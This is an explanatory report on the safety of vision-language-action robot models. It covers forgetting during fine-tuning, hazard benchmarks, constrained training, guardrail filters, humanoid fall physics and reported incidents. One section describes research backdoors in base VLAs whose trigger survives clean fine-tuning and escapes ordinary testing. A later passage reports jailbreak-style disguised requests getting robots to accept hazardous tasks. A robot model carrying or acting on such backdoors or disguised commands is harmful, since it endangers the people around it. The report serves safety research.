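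Even if a VLM's tendency to refuse survives fine-tuning, it may not affect the robot's movements. A VLM refuses by writing a sentence, while a model such as π0 always outputs a chunk of movements. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found a mismatch between refusing in words and acting safely. A direct test would give the same dangerous requests to the VLM and to the VLA made from it, and record what each writes and what the robot does. Until someone runs that test, an integrator has no basis for assuming that the robot will refuse what its VLM would have refused. Refusal can be trained into the movements, as *HazardArena* also shows. With added refusal examples, π0 completed only 4% of the unsafe tasks.

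### What a fine-tuned copy inherits

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone hides in a model and that appears only in response to a particular trigger. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) tested whether backdoors in base VLAs still work after a user fine-tunes the model on clean data. The trigger still produced the hidden behaviour in 95.3% and 91.7% of cases in two robot-arm simulators, and in 79.8% of cases on physical robot tasks. An earlier type of backdoor worked in only 32% to 39% of cases, so fine-tuning does disable some backdoors.

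Ordinary testing would probably miss the problem. Without the trigger, the altered models succeeded in 95.0% of attempts, compared with 96.4% for normal ones. Two identical models, each tested 500 times, would often differ by that much. An integrator also rarely has a clean version for comparison and doesn't know which trigger to try.

The researchers designed the backdoor themselves, so these results don't show how often published VLAs contain one. Liu and colleagues collected 58 records of attacks on robots and other embodied systems, and 61 of defences, up to mid-August 2026. They warn that such counts measure research attention, not the chance of an attack.

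Copies can also inherit weaknesses that nobody planted. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a VLA inherits its language model's vulnerabilities along with its abilities, and that developers typically freeze the image encoder or change it only slightly during robot training. If a certain pattern of glare makes the base model's encoder mistake a glass for empty space, a lightly fine-tuned copy will probably make the same mistake. The 71 fine-tuned versions of GR00T N1.7 on Hugging Face could all share such a weakness.

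That argument is based on how the models are made, and there is much less evidence from measuring how often copies fail on the same inputs. It is also weaker when fine-tuning has changed the encoder a lot, as with the degraded depth maps. A heavily altered copy may lose some of the base model's weaknesses and gain new ones.

### Ways to limit forgetting

The best-supported remedy for lost robot skills is to mix old data into the new training. In the three-weight example, this adds the sign-reading error to L, and training ends at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2, which satisfies both tasks. In the ten-task study, the researchers kept 1,000 samples from each earlier task, about 20% of its data. This cut GR00T's average drop on the object tasks from 75 percentage points to less than one. With 100 samples per task, both models typically lost 10 to 20 points. The researchers also tried penalizing changes to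 weights that had mattered to earlier tasks, but this barely helped. GR00T still lost 77 points and π0 61.

An integrator can only mix in data that it has. It can reuse its own table-clearing recordings when it teaches wiping, but not recordings that the base model's developer never released.

Mixing general images and text into the robot data has had less consistent results. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL on equal parts of both, and its general visual understanding still declined steeply. Hancock and colleagues tested two VLAs trained on both kinds of data. On reading text in pictures, MolmoAct scored 57.5 and π0.5 scored 10.0. The two models differ in size, design and training data, so this comparison can't isolate the cause of the gap.

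Another approach protects the VLM from the new action module. Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, explain that this module starts with random weights, so its early errors send disruptive corrections back into the VLM. In one of their examples, a robot running π0 was told to put a spoon in a bin and picked up a piece of rubbish instead. Freezing the VLM completely led to 0% performance, because a VLM that has never seen robot data doesn't represent a scene in enough detail for control. Their method, knowledge insulation, blocks corrections from the action module and trains the VLM on movements written as tokens, alongside ordinary image-and-text data. The robot then followed the spoon instruction correctly. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey from November, gives the same account of the problem and the solution.

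LoRA preserved a VLM's abilities well in one test. Hancock and colleagues used it to train Google's Gemma 3 on robot movements written as ordinary text, such as "move forward by 4.2 centimeters". The model kept more than 85% of its original performance on image questions, and its score for reading text in pictures fell only from 68.9 to 64.9. A version trained with arbitrary tokens for movements scored 64.2 on the same test, which suggests that LoRA, rather than the text format, prevented most of the forgetting.

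The two versions still behaved differently on a physical arm. When asked to pick up the item above a picture of Ash Ketchum, a cartoon character absent from the robot data, the version trained on ordinary text succeeded in 60% of 30 attempts and the version with arbitrary tokens in 30%. Both could answer questions about pictures, but the version trained on ordinary text was better at using that knowledge to choose a movement. The method is slow, with a median of 6.1 seconds to generate each group of actions, and it doesn't control the hand's rotation.

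Huang and colleagues had their model predict a few points along the hand's path and used ordinary software to fill in the rest. After 4,000 training steps, the model still answered 76% of the task questions. On five tasks with a physical robot, it succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 49% for the standard version, a difference that could be due to chance.

Aissi and colleagues repaired models after training. They calculated the difference between the weights of a VLA and those of its VLM,

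Δ = W_VLA − W_VLM,

split it into components, and learned how much of each component to keep. For π0.5, this raised the score on questions about photographs from 8.2 to 48.7. Success on three groups of simulated arm tasks was 88% to 93%, compared with 88% to 96% before. Language and movement can evidently share one set of weights, so forgetting isn't a necessary price of learning to act. The components have to be chosen carefully, though. A plain half-and-half average of PaliGemma and π0-FAST never completed a task.

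Yu and colleagues kept an untouched copy of the VLM next to the one they trained, so that the trained copy could draw on it. Success on a simulated arm rose from 52.5% to 58.4% with one of the VLMs they tried, but this required running two VLMs. Updates to Microsoft's Rho are even more limited once the robot is at work. Bagaria and colleagues train only a small module that chooses the starting noise for flow matching, and leave the main model's weights fixed. After fifteen corrected attempts, Rho could handle some situations at the edge of its earlier training. The robot still needs testing after these updates, because its movements change even though the main model doesn't.

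### Checking a model's origin and testing it again

None of these methods helps much if the base model or the new demonstrations are faulty. Li and colleagues note that developers commonly fine-tune VLAs on demonstrations from varied and sometimes unvetted sources. An integrator can at least check a model's origin. A checksum, a short code calculated from a file, confirms that the downloaded weights match the ones the developer published. A signed record can also list the base model, the datasets and every later training run.

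If someone discovers a weakness in GR00T N1.7, a company with complete records of this kind can tell at once that its table-clearing model descends from it. But a checksum also matches when the model already contained a backdoor when the developer published it. There is little evidence so far on how many compromised models these checks would catch. Liu and colleagues list provenance among the field's open problems, and find that most defences act on the robot's movements or while it is running.

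Retesting after every update catches forgetting if the tests cover more than the new task. For the care-home robot, they would include the old tasks, contrasting instructions such as "clear the table" and "leave the teacup", dangerous requests, and the forces and distances from earlier trials. An integrator needs about 110 attempts with each version to have a four-in-five chance of noticing that success on one task has fallen from 95% to 85%. Testing ten old tasks at two minutes per attempt would take about 37 hours of robot time for the new version alone. Even then, the tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor whose trigger nobody has thought to try.

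An integrator who fine-tunes a base model should therefore retest the strengths its developer reported, and should not assume that the reported weaknesses are gone. Suppose the developer reports that its robot stopped for a reaching hand in 98 of 100 trials, but often failed to notice dark walking frames. If the integrator then fine-tunes the model on recordings with no people in them, the stopping rate has to be measured again, because the 98% was measured with different weights. The robot may well still miss dark walking frames, because nothing in the new recordings would have corrected that failure.

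## Can the model tell that an action safe in one place is dangerous in another?

Suppose the care-home robot passes all its repeated tests, and a carer asks it to take a hot cup of tea to the person by the window. The robot should do it if that person is a colleague on her break, but the same delivery could scald a resident with dementia who may not realise that the tea is hot. Measurements of the robot's movement look the same in both cases, because it stays within its force limits and spills nothing on the way.

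Researchers call this semantic safety, which means whether an action suits the objects involved, the people nearby and what is likely to happen next. Physical safety, which covers collisions, excessive force and falls, is easier to score automatically. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) scores it by checking recorded simulator runs against formal rules. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that the benchmark found tabletop models with success rates above 90% were still unsafe in 18% to 28% of episodes. But the benchmark would not catch the scalding, because it needs extra signals to score burns, real spills or closeness to people. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) tests unsafe instructions and misleading images as well as physical hazards, and it also found that robots often complete a task unsafely.

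### Why a well-behaved chatbot may not make a safe robot

Alignment is training that makes a model behave as people want, for instance by refusing harmful requests. Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues argue in *Beyond alignment* (Science Robotics, 2026) that robots also need layered guardrails that take account of context. *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (Penn Engineering, 2026) explains why. A chatbot can refuse to explain bomb-making to anyone who asks, but a robot that makes tea has to pour hot water without ever pouring it over someone's hand. Barez, a co-author of the Science Robotics paper, adds in *AI robots can go rogue* (2026) that the tilt and the flow of water can be the same in both cases.

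Under one proposal, developers would give the model explicit written rules, sometimes called a constitution. They would also add safety checks at several stages of the robot's software and train the model on data that shows when an action is safe.

The kettle example shows that a robot's harm depends on context, so the claim hardly needs an experiment. Chatbots need some judgement about context too, which makes the contrast with them less sharp than it sounds. For example, a question about the maximum dose of a painkiller is routine from a nurse but worrying from someone in despair.

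Experiments support the claim that a chatbot's safeguards can fail in a robot. Barez describes tests in which researchers got several AI-controlled robots, including a commercial robot dog, to accept hazardous tasks by disguising the requests. The same systems easily rejected openly malicious commands. But these tests involved deliberate deception and models that plan in language. Care staff rarely try to trick the robot, and a VLA can turn a request into movement without writing a plan. Applying the results to a VLA that misjudges an honest request is therefore an analogy that needs separate tests to support it.

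The argument for using several layers of safeguards applies to engineering in general. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* also makes it, comparing semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Combining them helps only if they have different weaknesses.

### Pairs of tasks that need the same movement

*HazardArena* supplies some of the missing tests on VLAs, using pairs of tasks that need nearly the same movement but differ in danger. In one pair, the robot puts a power bank on a tray in the safe task and on a hob in the unsafe one. Without the safe task, a clumsy robot could look safe by accident, for example by dropping a fork before reaching a socket. A model that completes the safe task has shown that it has the skill, so if it fails the unsafe one, clumsiness is a less likely explanation.

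The full set has 51 scenarios covering electricity, fire, chemicals, food, privacy, property and injury to people. For the main tests, the researchers chose ten pairs and fine-tuned four VLAs on 1,000 demonstrations of the safe tasks only. They ran each model in simulation up to 150 times on each task in a pair. They also recorded how often the robot reached the point just before harm, for example by bringing a fork to the socket opening. The table gives percentages averaged over the ten pairs, calculated from the results for each task.

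| Model | Safe tasks completed | Unsafe tasks completed | Unsafe tasks taken to the brink |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| VLA-Adapter | 25 | 22 | 44 |
| NORA | 28 | 23 | 50 |
| π0 | 36 | 33 | 61 |

OpenVLA-OFT looks safest only because it performs poorly on safe and unsafe tasks alike. Early in training, all four models completed very few tasks of either kind, and as they improved on the safe tasks they also completed more of the unsafe ones. π0 reached the point just before completion almost as often on unsafe tasks as on safe ones (61% against 66%), so many of its failures to complete the unsafe tasks were probably execution errors. Microwaving an egg was an exception, as π0 reached that point in 35% of the safe runs and 11% of the unsafe ones, though an egg may be harder to handle.

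π0 behaved similarly on a physical Franka arm. Over five groups of tasks, with 100 trials for each instruction, it completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the unsafe ones. In the tests of handing objects to a baby, played by a soft mannequin, the rates were 89% and 82%.

The researchers then added examples of refusal to the training data. In these, the arm starts the task, approaches the danger and returns to its resting position. Unsafe completions on the physical arm fell to 0.4%, while safe ones stayed at about 47%. But the refusals apparently came from the same kinds of task as the test, so the result doesn't show that π0 would refuse when faced with a danger it had never seen. In simulation, the remaining failures were mostly in pairs that look alike, including the baby tasks.

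*HazardArena* also makes the problem easier than it is in the care home, because the instruction changes along with the danger. In one unsafe task, for example, the robot is told to put the power bank on the hob. A separate vision-language model caught 92% of the unsafe tasks from the text alone. In the care home, "Take this tea to the person by the window" is the same instruction whoever is sitting there. The camera may not show whether the person has dementia either, since it often isn't visible. The robot would need information from the resident's care plan, which is not among a VLA's usual inputs.

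### Recognising a danger and avoiding it

Google's ASIMOV benchmarks mostly test the earlier step, whether a model recognises a danger at all. The first version, described in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), contains 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions based on real scenes and hospital injury reports. The model achieved its best alignment rate, roughly the share of verdicts that matched what people wanted, with a constitution generated from data. That rate was 84.3%, higher than with human-written rules or no rules. This gives some support to the first of the three defences, but only for judgements, not movements.

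*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced the ASIMOV-2.0 benchmark. In one written scenario, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to identify the most likely injury and assess its severity and whether telling the grandmother would reduce the risk. Other parts of the benchmark use generated images and videos.

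| What the model had to judge | Material | Result for leading models in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The likeliest injury | Text | 92.3% correct on average |
| How a proposed action changes the risk | Text | Up to 74% correct |
| How severe the injury would be after the action | Text | Up to 66% correct |
| The last moment at which to step in | Video | Within half a second in 56% of videos (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
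| Which objects the robot may handle, given its limits | Images | Broke the stated limit in at least 38.6% of cases |

The models did best when someone had already described the scene in words, and less well when they had to work out what an action would do. When the input changed from text to video, Claude Opus 4.1's score for recognising risks fell by 27 percentage points and GPT-5's fell by 40. A robot has to work from video and act within the limits of its own body. Smaller, faster models, which are more likely to fit on board a humanoid, generally scored even lower.

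Even 92% is a modest score for a robot that works all day. In *What “Safe Robot” Means*, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) imagine humanoids handing coffee to care-home residents, and point out that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 movements. Most would be harmless, but a few harmful ones seem likely.

These are last year's models, and there are signs that the gap can narrow. Jindal and colleagues found that letting models reason for longer reduced violations of the robot's limits, especially for small models. After further training on just 200 examples, one of Google's robot reasoning models had a lower violation rate than any of the major general models.

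All of these scores come from answers to questions, with no robot moving, and a correct answer may not change what the arm does. Software agents have a similar problem. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), a review of research on such agents, cites evidence that a refusal in text doesn't reliably carry over to tool calls, the commands a model uses to operate other software.

ASIMOV-Agentic, released with Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026, comes closer to testing action. It covers requests for human help and whether the reasoning model refuses to make unsafe calls to the VLA. Parada announced the benchmark without quoting scores. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the reasoning model stopped a humanoid when a person was nearby and let it resume once the area was clear. The paper doesn't give the number of trials, and Google DeepMind describes a similar feature as "not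 a guaranteed safety-rated system". Stopping near people is also a different skill from choosing who should get the tea, and a robot that always stops near people couldn't hand over the cup.

The timing of such judgements matters too. Hansen and Xu report that the new model finds key moments in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. If coffee pours at 50 millilitres a second, stopping that late adds about 48 millilitres, enough to overflow a nearly full cup.

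### Training a model under a limit on harm

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, tried to build caution into the movements themselves. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which improves a model by trial and error, rewards it for completing the task. *SafeVLA* adds a separate cost, with one point for each step at which the robot does something unsafe. If J_r is the expected total reward, J_c the expected total cost and b the limit, training looks for the weights θ that

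maximise J_r(θ) subject to J_c(θ) ≤ b.

To do this, the software combines the two into one score,

J_r − λ(J_c − b),

and changes λ as it goes. If the average cost is above the limit, λ rises and violations count for more. If the cost is below the limit, λ falls.

Suppose b is 2, a hasty policy earns a reward of 10 with 8 violations, and a careful one earns 9 with 1 violation. With λ = 0, the hasty policy scores higher, 10 to 9. With λ = 0.5, the hasty policy scores 10 − 0.5 × (8 − 2) = 7 and the careful one scores 9 − 0.5 × (1 − 2) = 9.5. A developer could fix the penalty by hand instead, but the right value is hard to guess. In the team's comparison on finding objects, adding fixed penalties to a model called FLaRe cut its violations from 12.4 to 4.8 per attempt but lowered its success rate from 82% to 75%. *SafeVLA* had 1.9 violations per attempt and succeeded 87% of the time.

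The team trained a mobile robot with an arm in simulation, using 150,000 indoor scenes. The scenes included tight corners, obstacles that had gone out of view, fragile objects next to the target, items balanced on edges, and dangerous equipment. The table gives the average cost per attempt. The unfamiliar conditions changed the colours, lighting, materials or all three.

| Task | FLaRe, familiar conditions | *SafeVLA*, familiar conditions | *SafeVLA*, unfamiliar conditions |
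|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 12.4 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Pick up an object | 7.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Find and fetch an object | 43.4 | 8.1 | 11.1 |

In familiar conditions, the average safety cost was 83.58% lower than FLaRe's, and the success rate was slightly higher. In unfamiliar conditions, the cost of picking things up more than doubled, and with new colours alone it was nearly five times as high as in familiar conditions. Even then, it was well below FLaRe's cost in familiar conditions, so the training kept much of its benefit. The paper gives the cost of fetching in familiar conditions as both 8.1 and 9.0, but only 8.1 matches its overall average.

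The trained model also failed more safely. On practically impossible tasks, it averaged 2.2 violations, while FLaRe averaged 71.7, partly because FLaRe kept colliding with things. In the care home, a robot using the trained model might give up on a stuck drawer instead of repeatedly banging into the furniture.

What the model learned depended heavily on the hazards in its training scenes. When Zhang and colleagues trained it in simple rooms without hazards, its average number of violations per attempt at finding objects rose from 1.9 to 5.0. The unfamiliar conditions changed only how things looked, so they don't show how the model would respond to a new kind of hazard. The limit for finding objects also allowed an average of 2.3 violations per attempt, and halving it reduced the success rate to 82%. A limit on an average also permits rare disasters. For example, a limit of 0.01 scalds per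 delivery allows one scald in every hundred deliveries.

The costs hardly depend on context. Touching certain dangerous items, such as knives, counts as a violation whatever the reason, and none of the five hazards involves a person. *SafeVLA* therefore teaches useful caution around objects, but it doesn't teach the model to tell the colleague from the resident. Developers could add a cost for giving hot drinks to people at risk, but they would have to anticipate that risk and simulate enough examples of it.

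### Inside the model or in a separate component

Stronger reasoning models are attractive because they might identify a danger that nobody listed. A model with information about tea, burns and dementia could in principle infer that serving hot tea to a person with dementia risks burning them. Google DeepMind says that "thinking improves safety", and the ASIMOV-2.0 results partly support this.

Other evidence suggests that generally capable models don't automatically act safely. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes an evaluation in which a frontier model directly controlled a robot's hand. The researchers stopped the evaluation after unsafe actions damaged hardware. The paper also cites a drone benchmark on which models that write code very well often did badly on safety. In a set of deliberate attacks on GPT-6-series models, annotators judged between 72% and 94% of the attacks successful,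 and the models refused none. Attacks are a harsher test than honest requests, but these models are recent and capable.

Barez wants safety layers "that don't depend on the AI being right", such as zones around people that the arms cannot enter and a physical emergency brake. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, also argue for separate safety modules, which would keep movements within physical limits, make decisions that suit the context, and respect what people intend and expect. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (2025) reports that adding a safety layer to the output of several existing models kept their movements safe with little loss of performance. But experts had to specify the constraints for each task and robot, and the paper leaves open how to apply a more general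 idea of safety to other robots and settings.

A fixed zone can protect both the colleague and the resident from a swinging arm, but because it can't distinguish between them, it either allows the robot to hand tea to both or stops it from serving either. A separate component that does distinguish between them has to judge each case, and can get it wrong. *HazardArena* tested a vision-language model that had to approve π0's actions. It caught every electrical and fire hazard in the test but let every valuable item go into the bin. On average over the seven categories, it caught 77% of unsafe tasks and wrongly stopped 10% of safe ones. At that rate, a robot asked to serve 60 drinks a day would needlessly refuse about six, and busy staff might switch the check off.

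Adding a judge helps less if it fails on the same tasks as π0. π0 completes 33% of unsafe tasks, and the judge misses 23%. If the two failures are independent, about 8% of unsafe requests end in harm (0.33 × 0.23). If the judge tends to miss the tasks that π0 completes, the figure could be as high as 23%. This overlap is more likely when the judge and the VLA are built from the same base model.

Some of the Science Robotics researchers have worked on a middle course. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichadran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hallway that calls for different behaviour when it is crowded, empty or in use during an emergency. An earlier system, RoboGuard, described in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025), first reasons about the setting to produce safety rules, then constructs a plan that obeys them. In the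 care home, the first stage might produce a rule that the robot must leave hot drinks out of a certain resident's reach, and the second would make the robot's plan follow it. Separating the task of identifying danger from that of enforcing rules makes each easier to test. The first stage must still be right, because the second will enforce a mistaken rule as strictly as a correct one.

Separate components can limit the harm a wrong decision causes, but some part of the system still has to identify who is sitting by the window. Until a model can do that reliably, the care home can avoid the decision by having the robot carry only drinks cool enough for any resident and leaving the hot tea to the staff.

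## What can stop a wrong movement before it injures someone?

Serving cooler tea prevents a scald, but the robot's arm can still hit someone, and the robot can still fall on them. Engineers can protect people from a wrong output by the model by limiting the robot's force, slowing it near people, detecting when a task is going wrong, and programming motions that bring it safely to rest. In a factory, the last resort is to switch the robot off, which is a poor option for a robot that needs power to balance.

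### Stopping a robot that can fall

A robot arm on a table has a safe state that needs no power. When someone presses the emergency stop, brakes lock the joints and the arm stays where it is. But a standing humanoid needs its motors to keep correcting its balance, and if they lose power, its knees fold or its whole body topples.

A 70 kg humanoid releases about 550 joules when its centre of mass drops 0.8 m, though the floor and the robot's own frame absorb part of that. An arm with 4 kg of moving mass carries only half a joule at 0.5 m/s. Cutting the power to prevent a gentle bump from the arm could therefore make the robot fall and cause an impact with hundreds of times as much energy.

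People near a falling robot also have little time to get out of the way. If the legs give way completely, the centre of mass can drop 0.8 m in 0.4 seconds. If the joints stay stiff, a 1.7 m robot topples roughly like a pole. From a lean of 5 degrees, that takes somewhat more than a second, and the head reaches the floor at about 7 m/s. The falling robot can hit a resident standing 1.5 m away, even though its arms can't reach that far when it is upright.

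A humanoid's safe stop is therefore usually a movement in itself, and it needs power. Whether the robot can stop on the spot depends on how fast its centre of mass is moving. In a simple model that engineers use for walking robots, the robot can come to rest only if its foot supports a point ahead of the centre of mass by a distance of

x = v √(z/g),

where v is the speed of the centre of mass, z its height and g the acceleration due to gravity. For z = 0.9 m, the square root is about 0.3 seconds. At 0.3 m/s the point is 9 cm ahead, and at 0.6 m/s it is 18 cm ahead. If the centre of mass is above the ankles and the toes extend 15 cm in front of them, the robot can stop in place at the lower speed but has to take a step at the higher one. That step needs a clear patch of floor, which a narrow kitchen with walking frames in it may not have.

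Engineers can prepare several fallback motions. The robot can freeze its arms and keep balancing, take a step and then freeze, or lower itself into a crouch so that it loses the energy of a fall gradually. Each depends on working motors, joint sensors and balance software. If one of those has failed, the fallback may fail too, and cutting the power may be the only option. A wheeled base avoids much of this problem but can't climb stairs or cross thresholds.

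### What has happened so far

Several of the widely reported incidents of 2026 involved humanoids from the Chinese maker Unitree. In March, a robot dancing at a stage show in Shaanxi province spun towards the audience and hit a boy in the face with its arm, according to Origo's *Megvadult robot rontott a tömegbe, videón a durva jelenet* (2026), which cites the Daily Mail. The boy had seen it coming and tried to avoid it. Around the start of June, a Unitree G1 in a clown wig kicked a boy in the stomach at a tourist attraction in Xinjiang. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* reports that he wasn't seriously hurt and that his mother complained that staff reacted slowly. In September, an engineer narrowly escaped serious injury when a Unitree robot began kicking during a test, according to iefimerida's *Ρομπότ εκτός ελέγχου ρίχνει κλωτσιές σε μηχανικό*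 (2026).

These are press accounts, partly based on viral videos, not the findings of an investigation. Neither Origo nor NDTV attributes the movement to a vision-language-action model. In dances and martial-arts displays, the robot usually replays a fixed sequence of movements while separate software keeps it upright, and an operator may start or steer the show by remote control. NDTV quotes a social media user asking who would be liable if the robot was autonomous, but this hypothetical question isn't evidence of how the robot worked. The incidents show what a humanoid's limbs can do to a bystander, but not how often a VLA makes a dangerous mistake.

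A kick takes well under a second, so staff with a stop button can at best prevent the next one. Sometimes that helps a lot. In May, a robot at a school sports day in Xinjiang tripped, fell and then kept kicking at the performers around it. Cutting its power at that point would have stopped the kicking without the risk of causing a fall, because the robot was already on the ground.

The best-known lawsuit concerns Figure, whose humanoids run VLA models. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that Robert Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety, filed a complaint in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. He says Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns, and that it had dismissed several of his proposals for reducing risk because it wanted to bring a robot to market quickly. He also says he warned executives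 that the robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull" (quoted in Ngo, 2025, *Engineer says he was fired*).

In *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*, Thubron also reports Gruendel's claim that a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch-deep (6 mm) gash into a steel refrigerator door. Figure says it dismissed him for poor performance and calls his allegations falsehoods. These accounts come from the two sides of a dispute, and the news reports cite no court finding on the robots' strength. Even if the refrigerator incident happened as described, the cause could have been the VLA, the balance controller, a faulty sensor or a person steering the robot.

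A robot that can stop without falling over can still hurt someone. KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) covers a suit against Starship Technologies, which makes small wheeled delivery robots. A parking attendant alleges that one knocked her to the ground in a university garage in 2023. The main problem for such a machine is detecting the person in time. A humanoid must do that and also stop without falling over.

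### Limits that don't depend on seeing anyone

The simplest protection is to cap how hard each motor can push, even when a person is blocking the arm. With a cap of 12 newton-metres at the shoulder, a sideways push at the end of a 0.6 m arm can't exceed 20 newtons once the arm is at rest against someone, whatever the model outputs. The cap works in the dark, in steam and when the cameras have missed someone.

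A cap also limits what the robot can do. Holding a 3 kg arm straight out takes about 9 of those 12 newton-metres. The remaining three can support half a kilogram in the hand, slightly less than a full mug of tea. The integrator can raise the cap, buy a robot with lighter arms, or have the robot keep its elbows bent when it carries anything.

Limiting how hard the motor can push does little to reduce the initial impact of a fast collision, which depends more on the arm's speed and mass. To reduce that impact, the robot has to slow down before it touches anyone.

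### How a safety filter slows the robot near people

A safety filter checks each commanded movement just before the robot carries it out, and changes it only if it breaks a rule. One widely used kind relies on a control barrier function, a number h that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the edge of danger. For a robot hand that should stay at least 10 cm from people, h can be the distance to the nearest person, d, minus the margin:

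h = d − 0.10 m.

The rule limits how fast h may shrink:

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a constant that the engineer chooses. If the person stands still and α is 2 per second, the hand may approach at no more than 2h metres per second. At a distance of 0.30 m, h is 0.20 m and the limit is 0.4 m/s. At 0.15 m, the limit is 0.1 m/s, and at 0.10 m the hand may not come any closer.

Even if the hand always moves at the limit, it doesn't cross the margin. Starting from h = 0.20 m, the remaining gap after t seconds is

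h = 0.20 e^(−2t),

or 7 cm after half a second and 3 cm after one second. It gets ever smaller but doesn't reach zero.

The filter picks the movement closest to the VLA's command from those that satisfy the rule, so it does not change a command that already satisfies it. Suppose the VLA commands 0.6 m/s towards a resident 0.30 m away and 0.3 m/s sideways towards the cup. The filter reduces the speed towards the resident to 0.4 m/s and leaves the sideways speed alone.

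The filter guarantees the 10 cm margin only if the measured distance is right. Suppose the true distance is 0.15 m but the camera software reports 0.30 m. The filter then allows 0.4 m/s where the correct limit is 0.1 m/s. If the error stays at 15 cm, the hand touches the person after about 0.7 seconds, moving at 0.1 m/s, while the computed h is still 0.05 m. Contact at that speed may do no harm, but the filter has failed to keep the 10 cm margin. If the software doesn't detect the person at all, the filter imposes no limit.

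Errors of this size are plausible. In the earlier example, the head camera was 50 cm above the table and the cup was 50 cm in front of it. If the filter calculates distance from the same geometry and a knock tilts the camera down by 5 degrees, a hand at the cup's position appears to be about 60 cm away instead of 50, an error of about 10 cm that uses up nearly the whole margin.

If a resident reaches towards the robot at 1 m/s, h shrinks faster than the rule allows at 0.30 m even when the robot is still, so the robot's hand has to retreat at 0.6 m/s. The arm may not be able to reverse that quickly, and its elbow may be about to hit someone on the other side. On a humanoid, a separate rule for balance may also forbid the retreat. When no movement satisfies every rule, the filter has no valid output, and engineers have to decide in advance what the robot does then. The filter also needs more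 recent measurements than the VLA does, because a distance measured 100 milliseconds ago is wrong by 10 cm if the person moves at 1 m/s. The VLA may take longer than 100 milliseconds to make a single prediction.

The rule in this form also prevents some of the robot's work, such as handing over a cup, because the robot must stay 10 cm away from everyone. The integrator could shrink the margin around a resident's hands during a handover and rely on low speed and the motor cap instead, but then another part of the system has to detect when a handover is taking place.

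### What happened when researchers added a filter to a VLA

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, tested a filter of this type on π0.5 with a simulated Franka arm. Their system, AEGIS, works without retraining the VLA. A vision-language model first identifies, from the scene and the instruction, the one object most likely to be in the way, such as a milk carton. A second network locates that object in the image. Depth cameras in front of and behind the scene measure points on the object's surface, and the software discards the most distant fifth as likely errors. It then fits the smallest possible ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, around the remaining points. A second ellipsoid encloses the gripper, and h is the distance between the two.

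The team made its own test, SafeLIBERO, by adding obstacles such as wine bottles, books and coffee pots to 16 LIBERO tasks. It ran each method 1,600 times and counted a collision whenever an obstacle moved.

| Method | Runs without a collision | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 15.1% | 22.8% |
| π0.5 | 18.7% | 50.9% |
| π0.5 with AEGIS | 77.9% | 68.1% |

The filter helped the robot avoid collisions. It also helped the robot finish its work, partly because without the filter the robot sometimes knocked obstacles onto the object it needed. The filter took 0.36 milliseconds per step, about 2% of the total computing time.

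Around 350 of the 1,600 filtered runs still ended with a moved obstacle. Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper can't collide if the system picks the right obstacle and both ellipsoids fully enclose the real objects, and they attribute the remaining collisions to cases where those conditions failed. The vision-language model sometimes named the wrong object, or the second network found the wrong part of the picture. Discarding points sometimes made the ellipsoid smaller than the obstacle. In other runs, part of the arm above the gripper hit something because the filter covered only the gripper. In the plotted runs, h never reached zero, but h describes only the ellipsoids, so it can stay above zero even when the elbow hits an object.

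To avoid an obstacle, the filter sometimes pushed the arm unusually high or far to one side, into positions that were rare or absent in π0.5's training data. The model then moved erratically and didn't finish the task. A filter can therefore cause a distribution shift that makes the model's next commands worse.

The care home would be harder than Hu and colleagues' tests. Their obstacles stood still until something hit them, and the paper leaves fast-moving ones to later work. Their gripper kept a fixed orientation, and their robot couldn't fall. They also had a second camera viewing the scene from behind, whereas a humanoid with cameras only on its own body would see just the near side of an obstacle. The settings would have to change too. Their α of 10 suits obstacles like milk cartons, but with the 10 cm margin from the earlier example, it would let a hand 30 cm from a resident move towards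 them at 2 m/s.

### Detecting that a task is going wrong

A failure detector checks for signs that the task is going badly, so that the robot can stop, go back a step or call for help. A filter based on distance would not respond to a robot about to drop a cup, because the cup is not near the margin.

Earlier detectors usually needed training for each task, which is impractical for a model that takes any instruction. *SAFE* (2025) describes a detector that works across tasks. It uses the VLA's internal features, which are the lists of numbers in the model's last layer just before it produces a movement. In failed runs of different tasks, these features tended to drift into the same region. In one run, they moved there only after the robot dropped a pot.

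The researchers trained a small network to turn the features into a failure score. They labelled each training run as a success or a failure, without marking when the failed runs went wrong. One version of the network gives each moment a value between 0 and 1 and adds the values up, so the score rises as suspicious moments accumulate. The other version has a simple memory of earlier moments. Both add less than a millisecond to each prediction.

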